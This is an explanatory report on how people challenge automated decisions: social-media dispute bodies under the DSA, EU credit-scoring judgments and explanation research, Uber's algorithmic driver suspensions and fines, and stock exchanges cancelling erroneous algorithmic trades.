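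The worry about consistency has some basis. The Appeals Centre applies the platforms' rules, while Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026), a new Irish body, decides whether content is illegal. Because a platform may forbid things that the law allows, the two could reach different decisions on the same post without either being wrong. Speed also varies between bodies. HateAid found User Rights quick but waited months for bodies in Malta and Austria.

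### What the Commission is doing

The Commission has taken firmer action on internal complaints than on outside review. Meta's binding commitments cover its own reporting and complaint systems but do not require it to send evidence to dispute bodies or follow their rulings.

The European Commission has so far relied on research and discussion in its work on Article 21. It held a workshop with large platforms and national regulators on 20 October 2026 and published an external study, *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, the next month. The study concludes that the system is operational but needs clearer law, more consistent procedures and better cooperation. It covers fees, the exchange of evidence, compliance with rulings, which decisions users can challenge, and how platforms tell users about the dispute settlement bodies, but it does not assess whether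 any platform has broken the law.

The Commission is also collecting evidence until 22 January 2027 for a wider evaluation of the DSA, which it aims to finish by November 2027 (The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026)).

### What binding rulings would change

Binding rulings would make the clearest difference where a dispute body has seen the content and the platform has ignored its decision. For example, platforms would have to remove the hateful posts in the cases that the three organisations won.

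The effect on default decisions would be stranger, because platforms would have to restore about 5,000 accounts that no independent reviewer had examined. If the 35% overturn rate held for those accounts, the platforms were right to suspend about two-thirds of them, some of which presumably belong to scammers. Platforms would probably start sending the evidence to avoid this. A court's default judgment puts similar pressure on a defendant, because the winner can enforce it. At present, a platform that sends nothing risks little beyond a fee it would owe anyway, unless a regulator decides it has failed to engage in good faith.

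Some evidence suggests that binding review would also improve the original decisions. Before the DSA, Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec recreated content moderation as a laboratory game and added an outside dispute process whose rulings bound the platform. Sullivan and colleagues report that the players in the platform's role made more accurate decisions. However, complainants paid a significant fee, which they got back only if they won. The result may not apply to a system that is free to users, and it offers even less support for one whose rulings the platform can ignore.

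EU legislators made the rulings non-binding because critics feared that private bodies would take over the work of courts. That fear is reasonable, because binding rulings would let eleven organisations, paid by the case and using different standards, order companies to publish or delete what people say. A right to appeal to a court would reduce the danger but bring back some of the cost and delay that Article 21 was meant to avoid.

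The dispute bodies propose a less drastic change that would require platforms to follow a well-reasoned ruling unless they had a compelling reason specific to the case, and to state that reason. This would help people whose cases a body had properly examined. An enforceable duty to hand over the evidence would probably do more for suspended users like the photographer, whose dispute never reaches a reasoned ruling.

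Even if rulings were binding, they would directly affect only a tiny share of rejected complaints. Platforms reject roughly 57 million internal complaints a year, and the Appeals Centre received about one dispute for every 2,400 of them. Thomas Hughes, its chief executive, argues that rulings still matter because together they expose recurring faults. In *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*, Hughes (2026) points out that the DSA requires very large platforms to reduce systemic risks and lists implementing dispute bodies' decisions as one way to do so. The centre has given EU regulators the three organisations' cases as evidence of such risks. This could eventually lead to control over how platforms moderate hate speech in Slovak or Polish, but Hughes gives no example of a platform that has changed its moderation system as a result.

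## Credit scores and what must be disclosed to challenge them

People refused credit can lack the information they need to challenge the decision, much as the bodies that settle social media disputes often rule without seeing the post because the platform has not sent it. The lender knows that a low score led it to refuse, but only the agency that calculated the score knows how it did so. Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) gave applicants a right to an explanation from the agency. Several papers from 2026 argue that an explanation is usually not enough to show that a refusal was wrong.

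### When the score counts as the decision

SCHUFA, a German company, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. It assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and predicts that they will behave as the group has. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA had passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA sent her the score and a broad outline of its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

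The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the automated decisions that Article 22 covers. If SCHUFA had made no such decision, it did not owe OQ this information, and the lender could not have supplied it. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, so she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU how to interpret Article 22.

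In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself a decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. The judges reasoned that a narrower reading would let companies get around Article 22 by having one company calculate the score and another send the refusal. SCHUFA also objected that it had already erased the disputed score, but the CJEU answered the Wiesbaden court's questions anyway. Social media platforms use a similar argument to avoid outside review once they have restored a post.

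Whether the ruling applies depends on how lenders use the score. A 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, points out that the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of lenders' behaviour. A lender that seriously weighs the score against payslips and savings might fall outside the ruling, and an applicant would find it hard to prove how much the lender had relied on the score.

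Where the ruling applies, scoring is unlawful unless one of the exceptions in Article 22 covers it. The case then went back to the Wiesbaden court, which had to decide whether German law authorises scoring, as the law firm Michalsons explains. The judges there had already expressed serious doubts that it does, because the German statute regulates the use of scores but not their calculation. By then more than five years had passed since OQ's complaint, and no court had ruled on whether the entries about her were wrong.

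### What the agency has to explain

In the second case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract for €10 a month because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit as insufficient. Her score was in fact good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), so she had good reason to wonder what the company had done with her data.

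An Austrian court ruled, in a final decision, that Dun & Bradstreet had not given CK meaningful information about the logic involved in its automated credit scoring, or a sufficient reason for withholding it. She still did not get the information, as the company offered limited explanations and invoked trade secrets (Antunes, 2025, *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring*). CK asked the Vienna city authority to enforce the ruling, but it refused, deciding that the company had done enough. She took the authority to court, and in February 2022 the administrative court in Vienna asked the CJEU what the company had to disclose (*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, 2025).

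The CJEU answered three years later. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Sending her the algorithm does not meet this duty. CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, adds that a detailed account of every step does not meet it either. A broad outline like the one SCHUFA sent OQ would presumably fail too, since she could not have worked out from it how SCHUFA had used her data. The CJEU suggested that a company could explain how far the result would have changed with different data.

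A company that believes the information contains trade secrets must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally ruled out access when it would endanger a trade secret. The CJEU found this incompatible with the GDPR, so a company can no longer block access just by declaring its method secret.

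Showing the full model only to a judge is a sensible compromise, but it can leave the claimant with just a summary. The judge will not notice that an unpaid bill belongs to someone else, whereas the claimant would notice at once. The secret part is usually the weights, and she can ask for the data about herself separately, so she may be able to dispute a wrong entry without seeing the weights.

CK's case then returned to Vienna. Unlike Terry Carney's unpublished tribunal ruling against Robodebt, the CJEU's interpretation can help people who never sued, because it also binds other national courts that face the same issue. CK herself won a right to an explanation, but the CJEU did not rule on whether the operator should have given her the contract.

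Article 86 of the EU's AI Act will add another right to an explanation. People will be able to ask an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system what part the system played in a decision and what the main elements of the decision were. Most credit scoring of individuals counts as high-risk. The right also covers decisions in which an employee takes a real part, so it could help applicants whose lender did not draw strongly on the score. It does not include a right to have the decision reviewed. An amendment has delayed the right for these systems until December 2027.

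### Why "€300 more" does not show that the refusal was wrong

Suppose a lender writes to an applicant that with €300 more income a month it would have accepted him. This is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have had to be different for the result to change, and it is the kind the CJEU suggested. Suppose also that the lender uses a very simple rule and accepts anyone with at least 25 points:

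points = monthly income ÷ 100 − 5 × unpaid debts on file

The applicant earns €2,700 and has one unpaid debt on file.

as recorded: 27 − 5 = 22, refused

with €300 more income: 30 − 5 = 25, accepted

without the debt: 27 − 0 = 27, accepted

If the debt on the applicant's file is his, the lender applied its rule correctly and he now knows from the letter how to qualify. If the debt belongs to another man with the same name, the lender should have accepted him. He gets the same accurate letter in both cases, so he may spend a year looking for a better-paid job when he needed to correct his file.

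In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish recourse, which means learning how to get a better decision next time, from contestability, which means having information on which to demand that the organisation revoke the past decision. They argue that one explanation can rarely serve both purposes. Good advice concerns things a person can change, such as income or work experience, while evidence of discrimination concerns things like race or age. Both kinds of explanation can be true of the same refusal, so an organisation that wants to avoid trouble can choose the one that doesn't point to discrimination.

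Checking every combination of characteristics would take many explanations. In one example, a job applicant would still have been rejected if she had been white, or if she had been a man, but not if she had been a white man. With ten characteristics and only one alternative for each, there are 1,023 combinations to test.

Huang and Grote also distinguish between two standards of evidence. Information meets the triggering standard if it shows a serious possibility of error, which is enough to start a review, and the overturn standard if it is enough to change the decision. If the man with the unpaid debt learned that he was refused the loan because of it, and said the debt was not his, that should trigger a review. A letter from the creditor naming the real debtor should overturn the refusal. Huang and Grote use the triggering standard in their definition of contestability, which seems right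 because an applicant can hardly prove an error before he is allowed to look for it.

There is a good case for explanations, and Huang and Grote accept much of it. Counterfactuals are easy to produce, most people understand them, and a lender can provide them without revealing how its model works. Sometimes a counterfactual also exposes the error. If the lender told an applicant that she needed a lower debt-to-income ratio, and she calculated that hers was already low enough, she would know that something in her file was wrong. But she would be lucky to get that particular explanation. Huang and Grote point out that the lender could more easily show her its data and ask whether they are correct.

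They propose letting people ask the model a limited number of "what if" questions, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. The number is limited because someone with unlimited questions could reconstruct the model or infer private information. They leave open how much cost is tolerable, and have not tested whether applicants would win more often.

### What common explanation methods reveal about errors

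*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) examines mathematically how much an explanation can reveal about whether a decision was correct. It calls a refusal epistemically correct if the person's true chance of repaying, given the facts the model considers, is no higher than the lender's threshold. It then examines three common explanation methods: counterfactuals, LIME (which estimates whether each factor pushes the result up or down in similar cases) and Anchors (which finds conditions under which the model nearly always gives the same result).

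To illustrate their argument, Freiesleben and colleagues trained models on 1,000 German credit records. One model refused an applicant who had asked to borrow 1,344, but would have accepted the same person asking for 1,382. Most people would expect a larger loan to be harder to get. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, if that expectation is right, such a conflict shows that the model makes an error somewhere among similar cases, but it does not show that the error is in this applicant's case.

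For example, a lender might accept anyone whose chance of repaying is above 50%, and two similar applicants might have true chances of 20% and 26%. A bad model doubles both figures, to 40% and 52%, so the lender refuses the first applicant and accepts the second. The first can complain of inconsistency, but with accurate figures the lender would have refused both.

The model in the loan example was deliberately crude. It was right 68% of the time, while accepting every applicant would have been right 70% of the time. The example illustrates the logic but doesn't show how often commercial scores behave like this. An absurd explanation still seems a good reason for someone to review the file, even if most models have errors somewhere.

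*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) raises a different objection, which is that methods such as LIME build a simplified copy of the model's behaviour, so a person who challenges the explanation is challenging the copy. This is a fair objection to LIME, but it is weaker against the €300 letter, because a lender can check the letter's claim by running the real model again.

Freiesleben and colleagues think other evidence can justify a reversal. The most straightforward kind is evidence that the data was incorrect. If removing the other man's debt turns the refusal into an acceptance, the lender has to reverse its decision or admit that it doesn't trust its own model.

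An applicant might also have relevant facts that were not among the model's inputs, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that an ideal model with more information makes no more errors on average than an ideal model with less. Lenders rarely have a model that includes the new fact, so a human reviewer has to judge how much it should count. South Africa's rule against new evidence in grant appeals prevented reviewers from making that judgment.

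The remaining kind of evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues count as grounds for contesting a decision is disagreement among equally good models. A lender can usually train many models on the same data that perform about equally well overall but differ on individual people. Suppose 70 out of 100 such models would refuse an applicant and 30 would accept him. Whichever answer is correct, at least 30 of the models are wrong about him. This disagreement shows that the choice of model mattered. But since the 70 may be right, it seems too weak to overturn a refusal and would work better as a trigger for review.

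They argue that people in the EU may already have rights to all this evidence. The GDPR's right to express a point of view could cover new facts, and the right to an explanation could include testing the model with other data. The CJEU's suggestion in CK's case was more modest, because the company would choose which changes to report.

### A right to evidence

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) looks for evidence of what helps people win legal challenges to algorithmic decisions. Stewart, an independent researcher, collected 168 challenges from 2012 to 2025, in areas including credit, employment and benefits, and recorded whether the claimants had obtained evidence about how the system treated them. A challenge counted as successful if it led to a favourable judgment or official finding, a court order, or a settlement of at least $50,000. The table leaves out 48 cases that were still pending.

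| Access to evidence | Resolved cases | Successful | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 51 | 45 | 88% |
| Partial | 58 | 56 | 97% |
| None | 11 | 1 | 9% |

All six cases that failed despite full access were against online platforms. Stewart attributes this to an American law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. The quality of the explanation seemed to make no difference. Among claimants with evidence, 94% succeeded whether they had received a detailed explanation or none. Four claimants had a detailed explanation but no evidence, and all four lost.

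These figures cannot show that access to evidence causes success, as Stewart acknowledges. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, and judges may order disclosure more readily when a claim already looks strong. In borderline cases, Stewart also recorded partial access if the claimants could make specific, testable claims about the system, which is itself a sign of a good case. Stewart coded every case alone, and the paper's tables give different counts of resolved cases with no access (11 and 13). The study does show that claimants rarely won without access to evidence, but it does not give a reliable estimate of how many more would win if they had it.

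Stewart's proposal, "counterfactual interrogation", resembles Huang and Grote's but is more detailed. A person could ask, within 30 days of an adverse decision, to test the version of the system that made it with up to 50 altered inputs. In a hypothetical example, 58-year-old Maria scores 0.42 in an automated job screening with a pass mark of 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 and the score rises to 0.71. This would give her grounds for an appeal, in which the employer would have to justify the difference. It would not automatically reverse the rejection, so Stewart also uses a triggering standard.

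Companies might program their systems to behave better during tests, as some carmakers did with emissions, so Stewart wants regulators to run unannounced checks. Many people would also need help thinking of the right test. The man who was refused a loan could find out with a single query that the debt had decided his case, but only if he knew the debt was on his file. He would still have to prove that it was not his.

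## Uber's automatic suspension of drivers

The ride-hailing company Uber used software to suspend drivers when it suspected them of fraud or when passengers rated them poorly. An appeal court in Amsterdam and the Dutch data protection authority (AP) later reviewed this practice under the same article of the GDPR as the credit score cases. In 2023 the court ordered Uber to explain its decisions to three drivers. In 2026 the AP fined Uber almost €825 million, but none of that money goes to drivers.

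### How drivers lost their accounts

Uber's software searched trip data for signs of fraud, such as needless detours that raised the fare. Uber temporarily suspended drivers whose trips showed these signs. Low ratings could also get a driver suspended, and persistently low ratings led to permanent removal, according to the trade news site PPC Land (2026).

*Uber judgment*, a case note by the law firm BDK Advokati, explains that the fraud software applied dozens of rules. A driver avoiding a closed road may produce much the same data as one inflating a fare, and Uber could often have told them apart by asking. While suspended, a driver could earn nothing through the app. Uber also warned one driver by email in August 2020 that it might notify the police in some circumstances, and the appeal court noted that a fraud allegation could affect a taxi licence.

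### How the appeal court tested the human review

Four drivers sued after Uber permanently closed their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber replied that its software only flagged suspected fraud, and that a specialist team then investigated, with two members having to agree before an account was closed. The district court in Amsterdam accepted this as "meaningful human intervention", the law firm De Clercq reports. On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed about three of the four drivers and held that Uber had made those decisions solely by automated means.

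The appeal court wanted evidence that the procedure had worked as Uber described. Uber had not shown how its employees influenced the decisions, or what qualifications and knowledge they had. It had no record of contacting the three drivers or giving them a chance to respond. According to WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*, Uber also gave no examples or figures for drivers whom the team had spoken to after a temporary block, before deciding whether to make it permanent. The court concluded that the review was not "much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted in *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU* (2023), a statement by Worker Info Exchange, the group that brought the case. Requiring evidence of the employees' influence is a good test, because a company can have two employees sign every decision even if neither ever disagrees with the software.

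The fourth driver lost the case, and with it the right to an explanation, because Uber had held an interview before closing the account, which made real human involvement plausible. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, criticises the court for limiting that right to fully automated decisions, though he accepts that the wording of the GDPR is unclear. His objection is convincing as a matter of policy, because someone who has had an interview may still need to know why the software flagged them, especially if the interviewer started from the software's result.

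The court ordered Uber to tell the other three which factors had counted in the decision and roughly how much weight each had. The information had to be complete enough for them to understand and challenge the reasons. Uber objected that this would expose trade secrets and help people evade its fraud checks. The court replied that Uber could protect its secrets by giving partial information, so refusing to give any was disproportionate. In related rulings that day, the court gave drivers for Uber and its competitor Ola rights to information about how software set their pay and allocated trips.

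These orders gave the drivers information but did not restore their accounts or establish whether they had committed fraud. An Amsterdam court had gone further in an earlier case, ordering Uber in April 2021 to reinstate drivers, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). Reinstatement comes closest to undoing a suspension, though it does not by itself replace the income lost in the meantime.

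Even the order for information was hard to enforce. On 5 October 2023 the district court found that Uber had not complied in the cases of one driver from the UK and one from Portugal. Uber had sent more details about its human review, which the appeal court had already dismissed as symbolic, but nothing about the automated part. It had also tried to argue again that the decisions were not automated. By then it owed €584,000 in penalty payments (€4,000 a day for 146 days), according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by the drivers' union ADCU. The judge refused to cap the amount and wrote that Uber might be withholding information deliberately to protect its business model.

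These penalty payments put pressure on Uber and also benefit the drivers it keeps waiting, who are owed the money. But the payments are a penalty for withholding the explanation and are not based on the drivers' lost earnings. More than three years after the August 2020 email, two drivers still lacked the information they needed to dispute the accusation properly.

### The AP's fine

The AP's case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to CNIL, the French data protection authority, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The AP took over the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. The AP dealt with the complaint in parts, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). It fined Uber €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly and €290 million in 2024 for transferring their data outside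 the EU. On 21 August 2026 it announced a fine of €824,990,000 for the automated suspensions and for not telling drivers enough about them.

The events appear to have taken place from 2018 to 2022. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report based on the decision itself, gives those years, as does MLex's *Uber gets €825m GDPR fine in Netherlands over automated driver assessments* (2026), which summarises the AP's official statement. DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (2026) gives 2020 to 2022.

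The AP reasoned that Uber had breached Article 22 because a suspension stops a driver's income and no human had taken part in the decisions. Monique Verdier, the AP's deputy chair, said a human should have looked at the decisions first. In her view, a good appeals process would not have been enough, because the driver would already have lost income by the time anyone read the appeal.

The court and the AP condemned slightly different practices. The court ruled on permanent account closures for fraud, and Uber said two employees had taken part in those closures. The AP's finding covers temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, and both temporary and permanent suspensions for low ratings. Uber told Reuters that it never permanently closed an account for suspected fraud without human review, but the appeal court had rejected that claim for three drivers. The AP may have left out permanent closures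 for fraud because a violation was harder to prove. In the lawsuit, Uber lost largely because it did not back up its account of the review, whereas a regulator that imposes a fine generally has to prove the violation.

Uber also denies that it ever automated permanent removals for low ratings. It has appealed and calls the fine disproportionate, partly because it removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Its statement, reported by the US television station WPXI, said the AP had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago", and that drivers now get human reviews and can appeal.

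The AP agrees that the conduct has stopped. The fine came about four years later, so it cannot have been the reason, although the investigation or the lawsuits may have contributed. Uber's statement does not show how often its reviewers lift a suspension, and its earlier procedure also sounded adequate until the appeal court asked for evidence.

### Redress for drivers and deterrence for companies

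If the fine survives the appeal, Uber will pay it to the Dutch state. The fine equals about €4.8 million per complainant, but the 171 people who complained some six years ago will receive none of it. Drivers who want compensation have to sue. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action.

Another collective claim shows how much work it can take to estimate drivers' losses. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* summarizes a lawsuit over automated pay and trip allocation, in which a foundation seeks damages for people who have driven for Uber in seven countries since December 2020. The foundation commissioned economists, who provisionally estimated that 48% of the drivers in a Dutch dataset had ended up earning less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. This is the claimant's own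 estimate, and it concerns pay rather than suspensions. But a claim for damages needs some figure of this kind, whereas the AP could base its fine on Uber's turnover without working out what any driver had lost.

The best argument for a large fine is that it could deter other companies, and Uber itself, from doing the same thing. A company that cares only about money has a reason to keep a person involved in suspensions if:

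p × F ÷ (1 + r)^t > S

Here *p* is the probability that a regulator imposes a fine that survives appeal, *F* is the fine, *r* is the company's annual discount rate (how much less it values money a year later), *t* is the number of years until it pays, and *S* is what it saves by automating, in today's money. The numbers in the table are invented, based on a fine of €800 million, a discount rate of 10% and a saving of €15 million.

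| Probability of a lasting fine | Years until payment | Expected fine in today's money | More than the €15 million saving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 | €22.6 million | yes |
| 2.5% | 6 | €11.3 million | no |
| 2.5% | 2 | €16.5 million | yes |

With these numbers, an €800 million fine does not deter the company if it has a 2.5% chance of having to pay after six years. The same fine would deter it if the delay were cut to two years.

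Most companies probably face a low risk of a fine. According to figures cited by PPC Land, the Netherlands imposed fines in 0.03% of data protection cases from 2018 to 2023. Many of those cases were presumably minor, and a large platform under investigation faces a much higher risk. The AP alone has fined Uber four times. Appeals further reduce the chance that a company will have to pay, since courts have annulled, or companies are still challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far. Regulators also depend on complaints, but almost two in five people the AP surveyed in the Netherlands did not know they could ask for a human to step in.

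Companies may not weigh the savings from automation against the risk of a fine. Uber cites its figure of 126 removals for low ratings in 2021 to argue that the fine is too large. If that figure is right, one employee could have spent an hour on each removal and finished in just over three weeks. Automating the removals would have saved so little that even a remote risk of a fine should have outweighed the saving.

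Automating the temporary suspensions for fraud probably saved more, because there may have been far more of them and a dishonest driver can keep cheating while an employee reviews the file. Uber could have suspended drivers at once and phoned them within hours, which would have limited the harm to honest drivers. The AP might still have objected, because the first decision would have been automated.

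A company that takes the fine seriously may also respond by adding a reviewer who approves whatever the software recommends. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review warn that a nominal review is unlikely to satisfy Article 22. To enforce this, regulators would have to ask the same questions as the appeal court, including what the reviewers knew and whether they ever spoke to drivers, across thousands of suspensions.

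### The Platform Work Directive

In 2024, the EU adopted rules specifically for people who find work through apps. The Platform Work Directive requires platforms to tell workers about the automated systems that monitor them or make decisions about them. Workers can get human review of significant decisions and contest them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*. The directive also bans dismissal by algorithm, as Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) explains, and makes companies consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing such systems. Consultation could improve control because representatives may notice a bad rule before anyone loses income because of it.

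A directive generally needs national legislation to take effect, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to pass it. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026), which draws on reporting by EUobserver. In late November, Human Rights Watch had counted the same countries except Lithuania, and found that eight others, including Germany, had not published a draft. 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026) reports that Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had implemented parts of the directive.

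Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute did not find the delays especially dramatic, particularly in countries with recent or upcoming elections. She worried more that some governments would use the new legislation to weaken existing protections, and saw a serious risk of this in the Czech Republic.

The European Commission can take governments that miss a directive's deadline to the EU's Court of Justice, which can fine them. In 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million for implementing a whistleblower directive late. As with Uber, the people left without protection in the meantime would get none of the money. For now, drivers in countries without the new legislation must rely mainly on the GDPR to challenge an automated suspension, as the French drivers did in 2020.

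## Cancelling mistaken trades made by algorithms

When software makes a bad trade on an American stock exchange, an official can often cancel it within an hour or so, and both sides get back what they had before. The same rules apply to orders placed by people. But firms that trade at high speed by computer already accounted for more than half of daily share trading in 2010, according to InvestmentNews' *Stricter rules may be needed for high-frequency traders* (2010), so in practice exchanges use these rules largely to undo trades made by software.

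### How an exchange cancels a trade

Suppose a share last sold for $40. At 7 a.m., before the main session opens at 9:30, a broker's faulty program buys 10,000 shares at $44 each, overpaying by $40,000. The broker can ask the exchange to cancel the purchase as "clearly erroneous". The *Rules of the New York Stock Exchange LLC* define a clearly erroneous trade as one with an obvious error in any term, such as the price or the number of shares.

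Only a member firm of the exchange can ask to cancel a trade, for itself or for a customer, so an ordinary investor must go through a broker. The request must arrive within 30 minutes of the trade and explain why the firm thinks it was a mistake. If the price was extremely far off, an officer of the exchange may accept a request up to 60 minutes after the trade. The exchange notifies the firm on the other side, and each firm can see any written evidence the other submits. The officer generally decides within 30 minutes of the request, and no later than the start of the next day's main session.

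The officer mainly compares the disputed trade's price with that of the last sale before it. The thresholds below appear both in the rules that another exchange, Cboe EDGX (2026), filed with its regulator and in FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*. FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, oversees brokers and applies its version to trades made off the exchanges.

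| Situation | Main session, for securities without automatic price limits | Outside the main session |
|---|---|---|
| One security, last sale up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
| One security, last sale above $25 and up to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| One security, last sale above $50 | 3% | 6% |
| 5 to 19 securities within five minutes | 10% | 10% |
| 20 or more securities within five minutes | 30% | 30% |

The broker paid exactly 10% more than the last sale price, so the officer would normally cancel the trade. If the broker had paid $43.99, the trade would normally stand and the broker would lose $39,900. When fewer than five securities are involved, the officer may also consider other factors, such as a system malfunction or news about the company.

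Either firm can appeal within 30 minutes of learning the decision. The appeal goes to a panel of the exchange's chief regulatory officer, or a delegate, and representatives of two member firms unconnected to the parties. The panel generally rules the same day, and if it upholds the decision, the exchange charges the firm that appealed $500. Firms cannot appeal joint rulings by several exchanges, because those affect so many trades that the market needs a final answer immediately. They can still go to arbitration, which is slower but not bound by the thresholds in the same way.

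Exchanges now use this procedure mostly outside the main session. From 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m., automatic limits block most trades at extreme prices, and trades within the limits stand with few exceptions, according to the Texas Stock Exchange's *Clearly Erroneous Execution Rules* (2026). The limits took effect in 2013, after the two events that tested cancellation hardest.

### The 60% line of 6 May 2010

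On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, broad American share indexes fell more than 5% in five minutes and then recovered almost as quickly, an event now known as the flash crash. During the fall, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices more than 60% away from their values moments before. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. These figures come from *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the federal regulators of futures and securities.

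The exchanges cancelled these trades. According to SEC testimony given that month, exchange officials worked out a common standard as the markets closed, which was to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices 60% away from the last trade at or before 2:40.

The exchanges cancelled the trades because the prices were absurd, regardless of the cause. Nobody had shown that any firm had made a mistake. FINRA staff interviewed about 20 firms that had been especially active during the fall, and none identified a trading error.

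Traders complained to the regulators' staff about the 60% cutoff and the lack of transparency in the process. If a share was priced at $50 at 2:40, someone who sold it for $20 a few minutes later got the share back, while someone who sold it for $21 lost $29. Neither could have known the cutoff when they sold, because officials had not yet set it. The person who sold at $21 might have expected a cancellation, since Nasdaq's guidance, published in the Federal Register (2006), used thresholds of 3% to 10% for most single trades.

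There was good reason to cancel only trades far from the earlier price. Whoever bought at $21 took a risk while others were selling, and helped stop the fall. If exchanges had cancelled every trade 10% away from the earlier price, such buyers would have had less reason to step in next time. But this doesn't justify choosing the threshold after the trades.

In June 2010 FINRA proposed a fixed threshold of 30% for events involving 20 or more securities (Federal Register, 2010). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, approved the new rules in September. The rules also gave exchanges less freedom to depart from the published thresholds. Under the 30% threshold, the person who sold at $21 would have got the share back.

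### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Less than two years later, Knight Capital, a New Jersey trading firm, made an obvious mistake, and most of its trades stood. Knight used a program to send customers' orders to the market. In 2005 it had moved a section of the code, which broke a function that it had left in the program but did not intend to use. In late July 2012 it installed new code incorrectly. When the market opened on 1 August, some customers' orders triggered the broken function, and the program could no longer detect when it had filled an order.

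It therefore kept sending more orders. In 45 minutes it sent over 4 million orders while trying to fill 212, and traded more than 397 million shares (SEC, 2013). Knight was left with several billion dollars of unwanted positions and eventually lost more than $460 million.

Because the trades involved more than 20 stocks, the 30% threshold applied, and most of the prices were closer to the market than that. A rough calculation shows how this could happen:

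loss per share traded = $460 million ÷ 397 million = about $1.16

The average loss of $1.16 is about 6% of the price of a $20 share, but a trade had to be $6 away from the reference price to qualify for cancellation. Losses varied widely between stocks, and part of the total came from getting rid of the unwanted shares. Still, an enormous loss can evidently consist of millions of trades that each look fairly ordinary.

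A rule for cancelling trades based on whether a firm had made a mistake would have helped Knight but hurt its counterparties, who had traded in good faith at prices mostly within the published limits.

Letting the trades stand also left the loss with the firm whose software had failed. That loss pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The fine was less than 3% of the trading loss and came 14 months later, while the loss began within minutes. A company deciding how carefully to test its trading software should worry far more about such a loss than about a fine.

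Even so, the threat of such a loss had not made Knight careful enough. It had no adequate check that compared the orders leaving the program with those entering it. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent employees 97 emails identifying an error, but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The SEC also found that the firm had responded too narrowly to earlier incidents, without properly considering their root causes. It ordered Knight to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. An exchange officer could not have ordered this, because the officer decides only whether a trade stands.

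### Why a trade can be undone

Exchanges can review trades this quickly partly because they already have the evidence. Their systems record the time, price and size of every trade, so the officer can check a complaint immediately. Appeals Centre Europe often has to rule without such evidence.

The standard is also easy to apply, because an officer can compare two prices without understanding the program or finding out what anyone intended. In its 2006 guidance, Nasdaq said that price was the main consideration and warned that a firm's claim that it had made a mistake might not be enough.

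An officer can also act without a complaint. In an event involving 20 or more securities, if the trades are open to review, the exchange cancels every trade at or beyond the 30% line in the period it examines. Firms do not have to appeal, as patients do when an insurer refuses care, so the share of these trades that is corrected should be close to 100%. But this figure depends on counting only trades at or beyond the line as errors, which excludes most of the trades Knight's software made.

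A trade is mainly an entry in a ledger. When an exchange cancels one, it removes the trade from the public record, and the buyer no longer owes the money and the seller no longer owes the shares. The deadlines for cancelling are so short because more people come to rely on a trade as time passes. The buyer may have sold the shares to someone else, who may have used them as security for a loan. FINRA has a special procedure for pricing mistakes that continue for several days, but even then its officers cannot cancel a trade that has reached its settlement date, when the shares and money are due to change hands.

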